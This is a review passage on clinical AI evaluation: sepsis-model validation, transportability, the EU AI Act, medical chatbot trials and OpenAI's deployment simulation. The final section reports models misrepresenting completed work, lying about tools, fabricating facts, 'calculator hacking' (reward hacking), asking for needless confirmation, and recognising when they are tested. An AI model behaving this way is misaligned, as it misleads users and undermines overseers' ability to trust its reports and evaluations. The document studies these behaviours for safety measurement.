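In 2022, Epic released a new version that combines many small decision trees. Its developers trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. By August 2025, it was in use at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used the old version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and a test of the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it first. The table gives the threshold each health system would need to catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

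| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The AUCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, so this time the developer's figures carried over fairly well. The new version also beat the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, at every site. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues likewise found no general large drop in AUC before treatment, although under the Sepsis-3 definition it fell to 0.75 when they counted only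 scores from before the first lactate test.

Emory's threshold did not carry over to Michigan, where a setting of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour unless one is available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% at Michigan. The share excluded depends partly on how fast a hospital's laboratory works, which has nothing to do with the software.

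The model's measured accuracy can also depend on whether it is judged once per hospitalisation or repeatedly. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local retraining at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they judged each hospitalisation by its highest score. But for patients with sepsis, this method used only the eight hours before onset and ignored false alerts at other times. When the researchers repeatedly checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC averaged 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one instead of 6. The AUC fell to 0.53 when they simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do.

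Those lower figures depend on choices such as the eight-hour window. Wong, Currey and colleagues also assessed individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window, so 0.62 may be unusually low. But nurses and doctors deal with individual alerts, and frequent false alarms affect how they respond. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the first version's alerts in 2023. These staff were trained professionals, unlike most patients who consult a chatbot.

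### Transportability: recalculating a result for another hospital

A hospital that has read these studies still has to estimate how well the tool will work for its own patients. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of when a result from one population can be recalculated for another, which they call *transportability*. They developed it mainly for the effects of actions, such as giving a drug, but the same reasoning applies to a tool's error rates.

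The theory starts with a *selection diagram*. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means the first may directly influence the second. For a sepsis tool, a simple diagram might run from the severity of illness to the measurements in the record, then to the score and the alert. A square with an arrow into a variable shows the variable may arise differently in the two populations. Anyone who leaves out a square is claiming that this part of the process works the same way in both populations.

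Suppose that the only square points at severity. The two hospitals then differ in how many severe cases they treat, but a severe case is equally likely to trigger an alert at either one. In that case, the sensitivity at the new hospital is:

P\*(alert | sepsis) = Σ P(alert | sepsis, z) × P\*(z | sepsis).

Here z is a severity group, P refers to the hospital that ran the test, and P\* refers to the new one. The formula multiplies the sensitivity measured in each group by that group's share of sepsis patients at the new hospital, then adds up the results. Statisticians call this *reweighting*.

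An invented example shows how much the mix of severe and mild cases can matter. Suppose a tool catches 80% of severe sepsis cases and 20% of mild ones. At Hospital A, 80% of sepsis cases are severe, and at Hospital B only 20% are.

Hospital A: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

Hospital B: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%

The tool is identical in both places, and both results are correct. If Hospital B knew only A's overall figure of 68%, it would expect more than twice the sensitivity it would get. If it also had A's figures for each group, it could calculate the 32% without testing the tool, simply by counting its own severe and mild cases. (The direction of the effect is invented too. The nine-hospital study found that the real tool did worse at hospitals with sicker patients.)

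The calculation fails if the tool's detection rates within the severity groups differ between hospitals. Suppose that doctors at Hospital B order tests and antibiotics later than those at A, and that the tool relies on these orders. It might then catch only 50% of B's severe cases and 10% of its mild ones. B's real sensitivity would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%, although the formula predicted 32%. The diagram needed a second square pointing at doctors' orders, but no one could have discovered this mistake from Hospital A's data alone. The hospitals could try to repair the estimate by grouping patients by the timing of orders as well as severity, but only if both had recorded that timing.

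A different failure occurs when a hospital treats a group of patients on whom nobody has tested the tool. At a hypothetical Hospital C, 20% of sepsis patients are severe cases, 50% are mild ones and 30% are cancer patients, whom Hospital A does not treat. The severe and mild cases contribute 0.2 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 26 percentage points to C's sensitivity. The tool might catch none of the cancer patients or all of them, so the total could be anywhere from 26% to 56%. More data from Hospital A would not narrow this range. C has to test the tool on cancer patients or find a good reason to think they resemble one of the other groups.

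Reweighting also requires both hospitals to define sepsis and severity the same way, and this simple form of it does not work for the AUC. Sensitivity can be averaged across groups because each sepsis patient belongs to one group, but the AUC compares pairs of patients who may belong to different groups. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.92 for people who went home from the emergency department and 0.75 for those admitted from it. The average across all types of visit, weighted by their sepsis cases, would be about 0.77. The overall AUC was 0.89 because it includes many easy comparisons between very ill patients and people who soon went home. A hospital that planned to use the tool only for admitted patients should therefore expect an AUC much lower than 0.89.

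### One approval or a test at every hospital

Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the tool on its own patients, as do Ostermayer and colleagues. The case for checking the threshold locally is strong, because the setting that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across only four health systems. A local test also picks up differences that nobody thought to include in a diagram, such as a slow laboratory.

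Hospitals can test the model locally without putting patients at risk. Mass General Brigham and Tufts both ran the new version silently, storing its scores without showing them to staff. A silent test is also more informative than one after launch, because alerts can change when doctors order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers use those orders to help decide who had sepsis. But someone has to extract the records, apply a definition of sepsis and check the results. An editorial published with the 2021 study, and quoted by Fierce Healthcare, argued that health systems should employ data scientists for this work. It also warned that health systems might be unable to validate more complex tools locally, which would leave more of the burden on developers.

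Even with enough money, a small hospital may have too few sepsis cases to measure the tool's accuracy precisely. The study by Dutta and colleagues included two critical access hospitals, which are small and usually remote. In five and a half months, the two had 11,215 encounters but only 102 cases of sepsis under Sepsis-3. If the tool caught 60% of those cases, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 370 cases. If the two hospitals had equal numbers of cases, each would need more than three years to collect that many, and Epic might well have changed the software by then. Under the quality-reporting definition, the two hospitals had only 19 cases, and the margin would be about 22 points.

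A single large study is better at measuring rare groups and costs each hospital nothing. It can also be enough to choose between products. The second version beat the first at all four health systems, much as image-recognition models kept their order on new photographs, so another hospital has good reason to prefer it without running its own comparison. But the hospital can't learn from such a study how many cases it will catch or how many false alarms its nurses will have to handle.

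The two approaches therefore suit different purposes. A general approval could establish that a tool works in several kinds of hospital, before doctors suspect sepsis and under a stated definition of it. Approval would be far more useful if developers also had to publish sensitivity and false-alarm rates by patient group, because hospitals could then reweight those rates to forecast how the tool would perform on their own patients. A large hospital could check that forecast in a silent run and set its own threshold. Small hospitals could pool their results with those of similar hospitals, at some risk that the hospitals differ in ways that matter. None of this would show that patients benefit, since an accurate alert helps only if it changes treatment in time. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not study mortality, and Dutta and colleagues call for further research on the tool's clinical effect.

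### The EU AI Act's rules on setting-specific data

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the data used to develop *high-risk* systems, a category that covers AI in medical devices that need an independent body's assessment, and so probably a sepsis tool sold in Europe. Under Article 10(4), a system's data sets must take account, as far as its intended purpose requires, of features particular to the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which it is meant to be used. Under Article 42(1), regulators presume that a system meets this requirement if its provider has trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting.

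The presumption in Article 42(1) gives developers a reason to collect data from the places where they intend to sell, but it applies to the data, not the model's performance. Mass General Brigham trained the second version of Epic's model on its own records, which is the kind of preparation that the presumption covers. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, only 11% of the encounters the model flagged involved sepsis. Whether that is accurate enough is a separate question under Article 15 of the Act.

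The effect of Article 10(4) also depends on how narrowly regulators interpret "setting", which the text leaves open. If it means acute hospitals in one country, a developer could comply with data from a few of them, even though the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and MetroHealth needed 35. If it means each individual hospital, small hospitals may never have enough cases.

Other provisions fill some of the gaps. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points to Article 10(2)(d), which deals with assumptions about what the data measure and represent. Epic made such an assumption when it used billing codes to stand for sepsis. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people, information a hospital needs for reweighting.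 Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system and control its input data to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

Mukundan and colleagues would go further and require a "Validity Case" for each claim that an institution relies on. It would state the claim, the evidence and the limits of its use, and say what should happen if the evidence fails, such as restricting the system to a narrower use. For example, a hospital might allow sepsis alerts in the emergency department, where the AUC for Sepsis-3 within eight hours was 0.90 in the data from Dutta and colleagues, but not in intensive care, where it was 0.76.

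As passed in 2024, the EU AI Act was to apply its requirements for high-risk systems to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Either way, European hospitals buying such a tool in 2026 cannot yet rely on these requirements.

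## Medical chatbots: answering exam cases and helping patients

A medical chatbot often advises people with no medical training, whereas a sepsis alert goes to trained staff who can examine the patient before acting on it. The chatbot's users have to decide what to tell it and whether to follow its advice. The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but an exam question supplies all the relevant facts, and the score depends only on the model's answer.

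In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much the public benefits from this ability. Between August and October 2024, they randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through one or two of ten written scenarios, giving 600 answers per group.

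The scenarios described illnesses ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and included details of the person's lifestyle and medical history that might be irrelevant. Three doctors wrote them and agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Naming at least one condition on the doctors' list counted as success.

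Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did.

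### What went wrong in the conversations

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 91 to 99% when they were given the full text of the case. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the chatbot's reply could be.

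The chatbots made mistakes too. Two participants used very similar words to describe the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

Even when a chatbot suggested a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answers. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were right. Participants named 1.33, of which 39% were right, so they picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance. The scoring explains some of the omissions, because wrong answers carried no penalty and a longer list was more likely to contain a match. If one of two suggestions is right, someone who lists both will always have a match, while someone who picks one at random will have a match half the time.

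Each case had one correct course of action, so the length of a list could not affect the score. This choice also matters more to what happens to a patient than naming the condition does. The difference between the models alone and people using them was about 12 percentage points, compared with 60 for naming conditions. On their own, the models chose the wrong action in 44% of cases, so people who followed their advice perfectly would still have made many poor choices.

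### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues tested whether exam scores could predict these results. They used 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, choosing ones about the conditions in their scenarios. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in that scenario.

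Simulated patients were also poor predictors of how real people would do. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, well above the rate for real people. Their results were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either in all ten attempts or in none. In scenarios where simulated patients did 10 percentage points better at choosing a course of action, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better. The two groups' results for naming conditions showed no relationship. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise and could have missed a modest relationship.

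The trial's participants were not ill, and the fear or pain of real symptoms might change what people tell a chatbot and how they respond to its advice. The scenarios also covered mostly familiar conditions, for which a search engine may be good enough, so a chatbot might be more useful to someone with a rare disease.

### Splitting the gap into assumptions

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) used the trial's data to estimate where accuracy was lost. They treated the test on the doctors' text as a benchmark that relies on several assumptions about how the chatbot is used, then removed those assumptions one after another.

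| What the researchers measured | Relevant condition named | Fall (points) | Assumption removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the doctors' text | 95% | | |
| Model's answer to one message in a participant's words | 83% | 12 | Users write like doctors |
| Model's suggestions over a whole conversation | 64% | 19 | Users send a single message |
| Participant's final answer | 34% | 30 | Users adopt the model's answer |

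The first two are *task assumptions*, which concern whether the prompts and replies in the test resemble those in use. A developer can test them with conversation data alone, by collecting real messages, comparing them with the benchmark's and measuring how much accuracy falls. If it falls a lot, the developer can add such messages to the benchmark.

The last is an *outcome assumption*, because it concerns what happens after the reply. Testing it requires a behavioural study that records what people decide. Another outcome assumption is that a proxy outcome tracks patients' health. Reweighting can sometimes correct for a different mix of patients, but recalculating benchmark scores cannot show whether someone who reads "go to hospital" will go.

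The exact shares are less certain than they look in the table. By the trial's own counts, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average, not 64%. Using 69% would move about 5 points from the conversation step to the participants' decisions.

### Why the order of removal matters

How far accuracy falls when one assumption is removed depends on which others have already been removed. If a participant started a conversation by pasting in the doctors' full text, the model would have little need to ask for missing details, so accuracy might fall only from 95% to 90% (an invented figure). Switching to the participant's own words would then lower it from 90% to 64%. In this order, conversation accounts for 5 points and wording for 26, instead of 19 and 12. The total is 31 points either way, because both orders start at 95% and end at 64%.

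The division between task and outcome assumptions also depends on the order in which they are considered. Participants named a relevant condition about 53% as often as the model mentioned one (34 ÷ 64 = 0.53). If the same ratio had applied when the model had the doctors' text, letting people make the decision would have reduced accuracy by 45 points, from 95% to about 50%, and the two task assumptions together would have accounted for only 16 points.

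Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the breakdown is approximate and recommend using it to decide which assumptions to test first. An assumption is probably important if it causes a large fall in several different orders. They say better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap, but that figure depends on the order they chose. Better benchmarks would close even less of the gap in the alternative order, so their broader conclusion that benchmarks alone are not enough holds in both orders.

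### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

Raman and colleagues propose a *BenchmarkCard* to make such assumptions visible. It is a short form that a benchmark's designers fill in once. Anyone considering a particular use then adds a column on whether each answer holds for that use. The table below is a shortened version of their card for the trial. The benchmark here is the test of the models alone.

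| Question | Type of assumption | Designers' answer | Does it hold for patients using a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Task | Experienced doctors | No, patients write their own messages |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Task | Yes | Partly, since patients may leave things out |
| Is there one message or a conversation? | Task | One message | No, patients have conversations |
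| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No, the patient decides |
| What outcome does the benchmark measure? | Outcome | How often the model is right | No, the result depends on what patients do |

A health service can use the card to see which assumptions fail, but not how much each failure reduces accuracy. *Staged evaluation* is a procedure for finding out. The health service first compares the card with its own plans. It then collects some real conversations to test the task assumptions, and improves the model or the benchmark where accuracy falls sharply. Next, it ranks the outcome assumptions by their likely effect and by how much evidence already exists, before running behavioural studies or randomised trials on the most important ones. It can also make an assumption true by changing the service, for example by sending reminders that make patients more likely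 to follow the advice.

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, start by asking the organisation's staff and other affected people which outcomes matter to them, before anyone chooses a test.

One objection is that this testing costs too much. Raman and colleagues reply that testing task assumptions takes only a few samples, which is roughly right for large effects. If the cases are independent, about 100 answers of each kind would detect a fall from 95% to 83% four times in five. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% as reliably would take more than 400 of each. The behavioural study is the expensive part, and the earlier stages at least prevent a health service from paying for one on a chatbot that cannot understand patients' messages.

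Nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards improve decisions. Raman and colleagues suggest that coding needs such checks less, because coding tests represent deployment. But METR's maintainers rejected most of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, so distinguishing task assumptions from outcome assumptions would be useful in coding too.

### Health workers in Nigeria and the value of their approval

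It is easy to ask people who use a tool at work whether it helps them. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared such opinions with stronger evidence at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, where 21 community health workers saw 660 patients in early 2025. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, received comments from an LLM and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient independently, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.

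The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of cases said that the LLM had helped them provide better care, but the clinic doctors saw little improvement. The doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the LLM's comments reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6. The revised plans omitted necessary medicines slightly less often but included more tests of little use. For patients whose laboratory results confirmed one of the three illnesses, the revised plan was no more likely than the original to include a test for it.

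Approval was a poor proxy outcome here, partly because the workers approved of almost everything. They followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. How the researchers asked about errors also affected the answers. Workers reported an LLM error in only 0.5% of cases when they had to write an explanation, but 56% agreed in a survey at the end that the LLM sometimes made errors.

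Expert reviews of written notes also gave a more favourable picture. Academic doctors who had never met the 59 patients judged that the LLM's comments reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The clinic doctors put the reduction at 4 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A reviewer can check whether a plan fits the notes, but cannot tell what the health worker failed to notice or write down. The clinic doctors may not have been right, however, because the academic doctors had more training and much of the disagreement was about how much patients with high blood pressure would gain from extra care. The researchers chose these 59 patients because the clinic doctors had seen serious problems or large changes in their plans, so the figures do not describe typical patients.

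Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such tools are not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries. Their study measured the quality of plans rather than patients' health, because the clinic doctors treated every patient without using the LLM's advice.

### Penda Health's tool in Kenya

A study of a tool in regular use was more encouraging. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, checks a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician may ignore and red for a warning the clinician must read before continuing.

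*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. When clinicians had the tool, the doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7.2 fewer per 100 visits).

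AI Consult used GPT-4o, one of the models that had failed to help the public in the trial by Bean and colleagues. Clinicians were better placed to benefit because they knew what to record, and the tool read their notes automatically instead of waiting for a question. Penda also worked hard to get them to use it. In the first month, clinicians left nearly as many serious warnings unresolved as colleagues who could not see them. The number fell substantially after Penda appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how their responses to warnings compared with those of their peers.

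Doctors measured the reduction in errors by rating clinicians' notes, the kind of review that had looked too favourable in Nigeria. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve their ratings even if treatment stays the same. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, which fits this concern, although a better history can also lead to better treatment. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI funded the study, chose the doctors who rated the notes and took part in the analysis.

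A randomised trial then measured patients' health directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave 52 of Penda's clinical officers access to AI Consult and compared them with 51 without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Again, experts who reviewed notes gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

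After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate reversed direction, to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. The plausible range was from 13 fewer to 1 more. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The busiest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group.

The trial therefore rules out a large benefit more convincingly than a small one. Penda receives over 1,000 visits a day, so 5 fewer failures per 1,000 would be worth having for a tool that cost about 4 US cents per patient. Confirming modest effects on rare events such as hospital admission or death could take more than 100,000 patients. Unlike the earlier study, this trial also gave clinicians no extra incentives to follow the advice. In 1,000 visits with red warnings, experts rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, but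 clinicians followed it fully in only about 20%.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer heard an infant's heart murmur that she says she would have missed without the tool. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Such a case can matter enormously to one family without visibly changing a 14-day average.

### Newer models

The models in the trial by Bean and colleagues date from 2024, and Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. Newer models could reduce both parts of the gap that Raman and colleagues measured. A model that asks better questions would uncover symptoms the patient hadn't mentioned, and one that clearly identifies the most likely condition and the right course of action would be easier to follow. But exam scores don't measure whether people follow the advice.

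In one study, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, but it had to choose one of four options and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) responded to that study in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 17 scenarios, comparing this exam format with messages written the way patients write. They attribute the failures to the exam format.

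Their comparison covers task assumptions but had no human users, so it does not repeat the trial by Bean and colleagues. A trial listed on the website Syfrah comes closer. It randomly assigns members of the public to use DeepSeek or a search engine and compares their diagnoses and care decisions with their first guesses, the model's own answers and doctors' decisions.

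## OpenAI's deployment simulation: forecasting behaviour from real conversations

Bean and colleagues found that patients played by an AI model were a poor guide to how real people would use a medical chatbot. A company whose chatbot is already in use can instead draw on records of what real users wrote. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called *deployment simulation*, which tests a new model on such records before release. The new model continues conversations that people had with an older model, and the researchers count how often it misbehaves.

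Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, wanted to avoid three weaknesses of ordinary safety tests. Test writers cannot anticipate every situation in which a model might misbehave. They also deliberately choose difficult prompts, so a model that fails 5% of them might fail in one in 10,000 ordinary conversations, or one in a million. Finally, models often recognise that they are being tested, which may change how they behave.

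### The five steps

First, the researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a user message, which may come several exchanges in. Second, the new model writes the next reply in a setting that imitates the live product. Third, an automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. Fourth, the researchers add any new kinds to their list, finalise the instructions for the AI graders that label the replies, and record the rate of each misbehaviour as a forecast. Fifth, if the company releases the model, they run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecasts.

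Williams and colleagues applied the method to four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying information. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern content that ChatGPT should not produce, such as harassment, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

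The evidence covers only some ChatGPT conversations. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also left out developers who build the model into their own software. The forecasts may not hold for any of these groups.

An accurate forecast also does not show that the graders are accurate. A grader that misses half of all invented facts will do so both before and after release, so the predicted and measured rates will still agree. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, but acknowledge that the labels may be imperfect.

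### How the forecasts compared with real use

Developers most want to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions with those from OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover nine categories, which gives 27 comparisons across three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the usual tests did so in 7 (54%). Across all 27, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the usual tests in 16.

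The hard prompts led to wrong predictions in 6 of the 13 cases. Three of those 6 concern extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the tests predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 out of 10. Only 4 of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. The other 9 are retrospective, because the models involved were already in use.

Each prediction of direction compared two simulated rates, so an error that affected the old and new models equally cancelled out. For harassment, the simulated rate rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The simulation correctly predicted an increase but greatly underestimated its size. Similarly, in the rebuilt ImageNet tests, comparisons between models carried over better than the scores themselves.

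The forecasts of actual rates were often fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, such as forecasting 15 or 6.7 cases when the real number was 10. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91. A high correlation is easier to reach here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rates correlate with the real ones at about 0.88, but the real rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, do almost as well, at about 0.87.

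A useful forecast therefore has to be more accurate than the assumption that nothing will change. The table compares the two for eight of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. An error of 2 means the forecast was double or half the real rate.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
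| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

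Overall, the simulation did not beat "no change". Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues had chosen a score that measures how surprising each forecast makes the real outcome:

score = −(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) ÷ N,

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of cases in N real replies. Lower is better. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Its success with lying about tools almost exactly offset its failure with fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

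Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This suggests that it detects real changes but adds errors of its own when little has changed. Nobody knows before release which rates will change, so a developer can't use this pattern to decide when to trust the simulation, and can see only where the forecast differs from the old rate. In six categories, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by about a factor of two or more. The real rate then moved in the predicted direction in four of these and in the opposite direction in the other two, fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

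### Which forecasts came before the release

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the following day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the new forecasts. But anyone deciding in March whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first forecasts.

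After seeing the outcomes, the team also corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures. One was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both corrections made the simulation look worse. In the table below, p is the probability that chance alone would produce an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation were no better than the method it is compared with.

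| Version | Better than "no change" | p | Better than hard prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, improved simulation | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before the release did not clearly outperform either alternative. In the final figures, the simulation does better than the hard prompts, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes.

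### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web-browsing tool to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, in which a model earns credit in training without doing what its developers wanted. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model and found that the audit would have revealed the problem in advance. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the behaviour was unusually common.

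For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 17 cases of calculator hacking per million replies, and the real rate was 352. A developer who relied on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall to less than a sixth of its earlier level, but it more than tripled.

An error like this can come from two places. The simulated *environment* may differ from the live product, for example in how its tools respond. The *mix of conversations* may also change, because people use the new model for different things. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had started with GPT-5.4 itself. This "replay" used the right conversations, so any difference between it and the real rate must come from the environment:

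forecast ÷ real rate = (replay ÷ real rate) × (forecast ÷ replay).

The first bracket is the part of the error due to the environment, and the second is the part due to the conversation mix. Suppose the real rate is 30, the replay gives 10 and the original forecast was 12. The environment reduced the estimate to a third of the real rate, and the older conversations then raised it by a fifth. The two errors partly cancelled, leaving the forecast at 40% of the real rate.

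In the real data, the environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated replies and the live product's, which they have since fixed. Engineers can correct this kind of fault, though they cannot control what people will ask next month. But developers can replay GPT-5.4's own conversations only after its release, so they cannot use the replay beforehand to measure a particular forecast's error.

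The conversations also become outdated. The rate of a typical misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, so using only the latest conversations might improve the forecasts. However, OpenAI also revised the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation.

### Evaluation awareness

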